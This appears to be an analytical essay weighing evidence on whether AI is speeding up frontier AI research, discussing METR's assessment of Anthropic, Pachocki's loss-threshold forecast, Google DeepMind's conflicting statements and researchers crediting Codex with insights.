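The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. In November METR assessed the company using its internal version of the ECI and other information, much of which METR could not publish. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, METR guessed that AI was the main reason, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Training compute had not grown any faster, and Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme version of the argument that a shortage of chips will hold research back.

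The blogger nostalgebraist gives a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025, but did so by about the same factor, and each company has sped up only once. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, that would explain its speed-up without AI agents, which nobody credited for OpenAI's.

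This is hard to rule out from the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher's favoured interpretation appears in METR's report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

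METR's guess deserves some weight because METR had access to figures and people that its critics did not. But even if the guess is right, AI could have doubled the rate of progress by writing code and running experiments for people who had the ideas. Davidson says the cause might be better coding help than expected, better performance at AI research, or something else. The sceptical argument is only that this sort of help will not produce a paradigm-level breakthrough.

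### Pachocki's avalanche

Pachocki bases his forecast of an avalanche of pretraining advances, possibly as soon as 2027, on OpenAI's experience with mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions to problems that people had worked on for years began to appear one after another in its Slack threads. He thinks research on pretraining algorithms could go the same way, and says AI has already begun to contribute ideas for it.

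On current trends, Pachocki also expects another set of new abilities, which nobody can yet name or test for, at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months at the pace since February, or in about a year and a half to two and a half years at the earlier pace. The timing of these abilities therefore depends a good deal on gw's question of whether the recent pace can last.

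The argument relies on a single precedent, and people noticed the threshold at 0.76 only after models had crossed it. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pretraining researchers can use loss as a score, but it is much less dependable than a proof checker is in mathematics.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further than Pachocki. He argues that AI research requires far less intellectual power than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models are already intelligent enough to automate all of it. He thinks they lack know-how, infrastructure and experiments. Wang doesn't address choosing which question to research, a step that proving the hypothesis doesn't require because Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859.

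A large number of such advances wouldn't necessarily contradict the sceptics either. A hundred refinements to the transformer could lower the loss dramatically without changing what kind of system people build, and a breakthrough in continual learning might hardly affect the loss.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

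In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He was using the term loosely, to mean any help that AI gives in building its successors.

The two statements can both be true if each advance is harder to find than the last, because AI could then be doing a great deal of useful work and only keeping progress at its old rate. The company may also have changed its mind within two months, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely in an interview. The October report deserves more weight because it gives figures, and because an AI company has little to gain from understating its progress. But the 88% figure is less informative than it seems, because it counts a one-line instruction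 from a person the same as a complete rewrite and doesn't record who had the idea.

### What laboratories have credited to AI

As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have publicly named an AI-invented architecture or learning method that a frontier model uses.

The companies have credited AI with other contributions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, made Gemini's training slightly faster without changing the architecture. Clark said earlier models played a major part in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model.

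Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra have come closest to crediting AI with an idea. According to 虎嗅网, some of them said that key insights had come from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said that an algorithm of theirs worked only after they changed it as Codex had suggested. This is some evidence that AI contributes more than code to frontier models. But OpenAI has not said what the insights were or how much they lowered the loss, and a person took part in each exchange. The researchers might have had the same insights alone or by talking to a colleague.

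Anyone can look up who proposed the optimiser Muon and which large models later used it. An AI could already have made a similar contribution inside a company without anyone outside knowing, because the leading laboratories keep their architectures secret and would not want to give a competitor a valuable method. But they would also like to announce that their AI had invented something important, and could do so without revealing the details. They haven't, which is some evidence that nothing so clear-cut has happened. The evidence isn't strong, because most of the models that might have done it are less than a year old.
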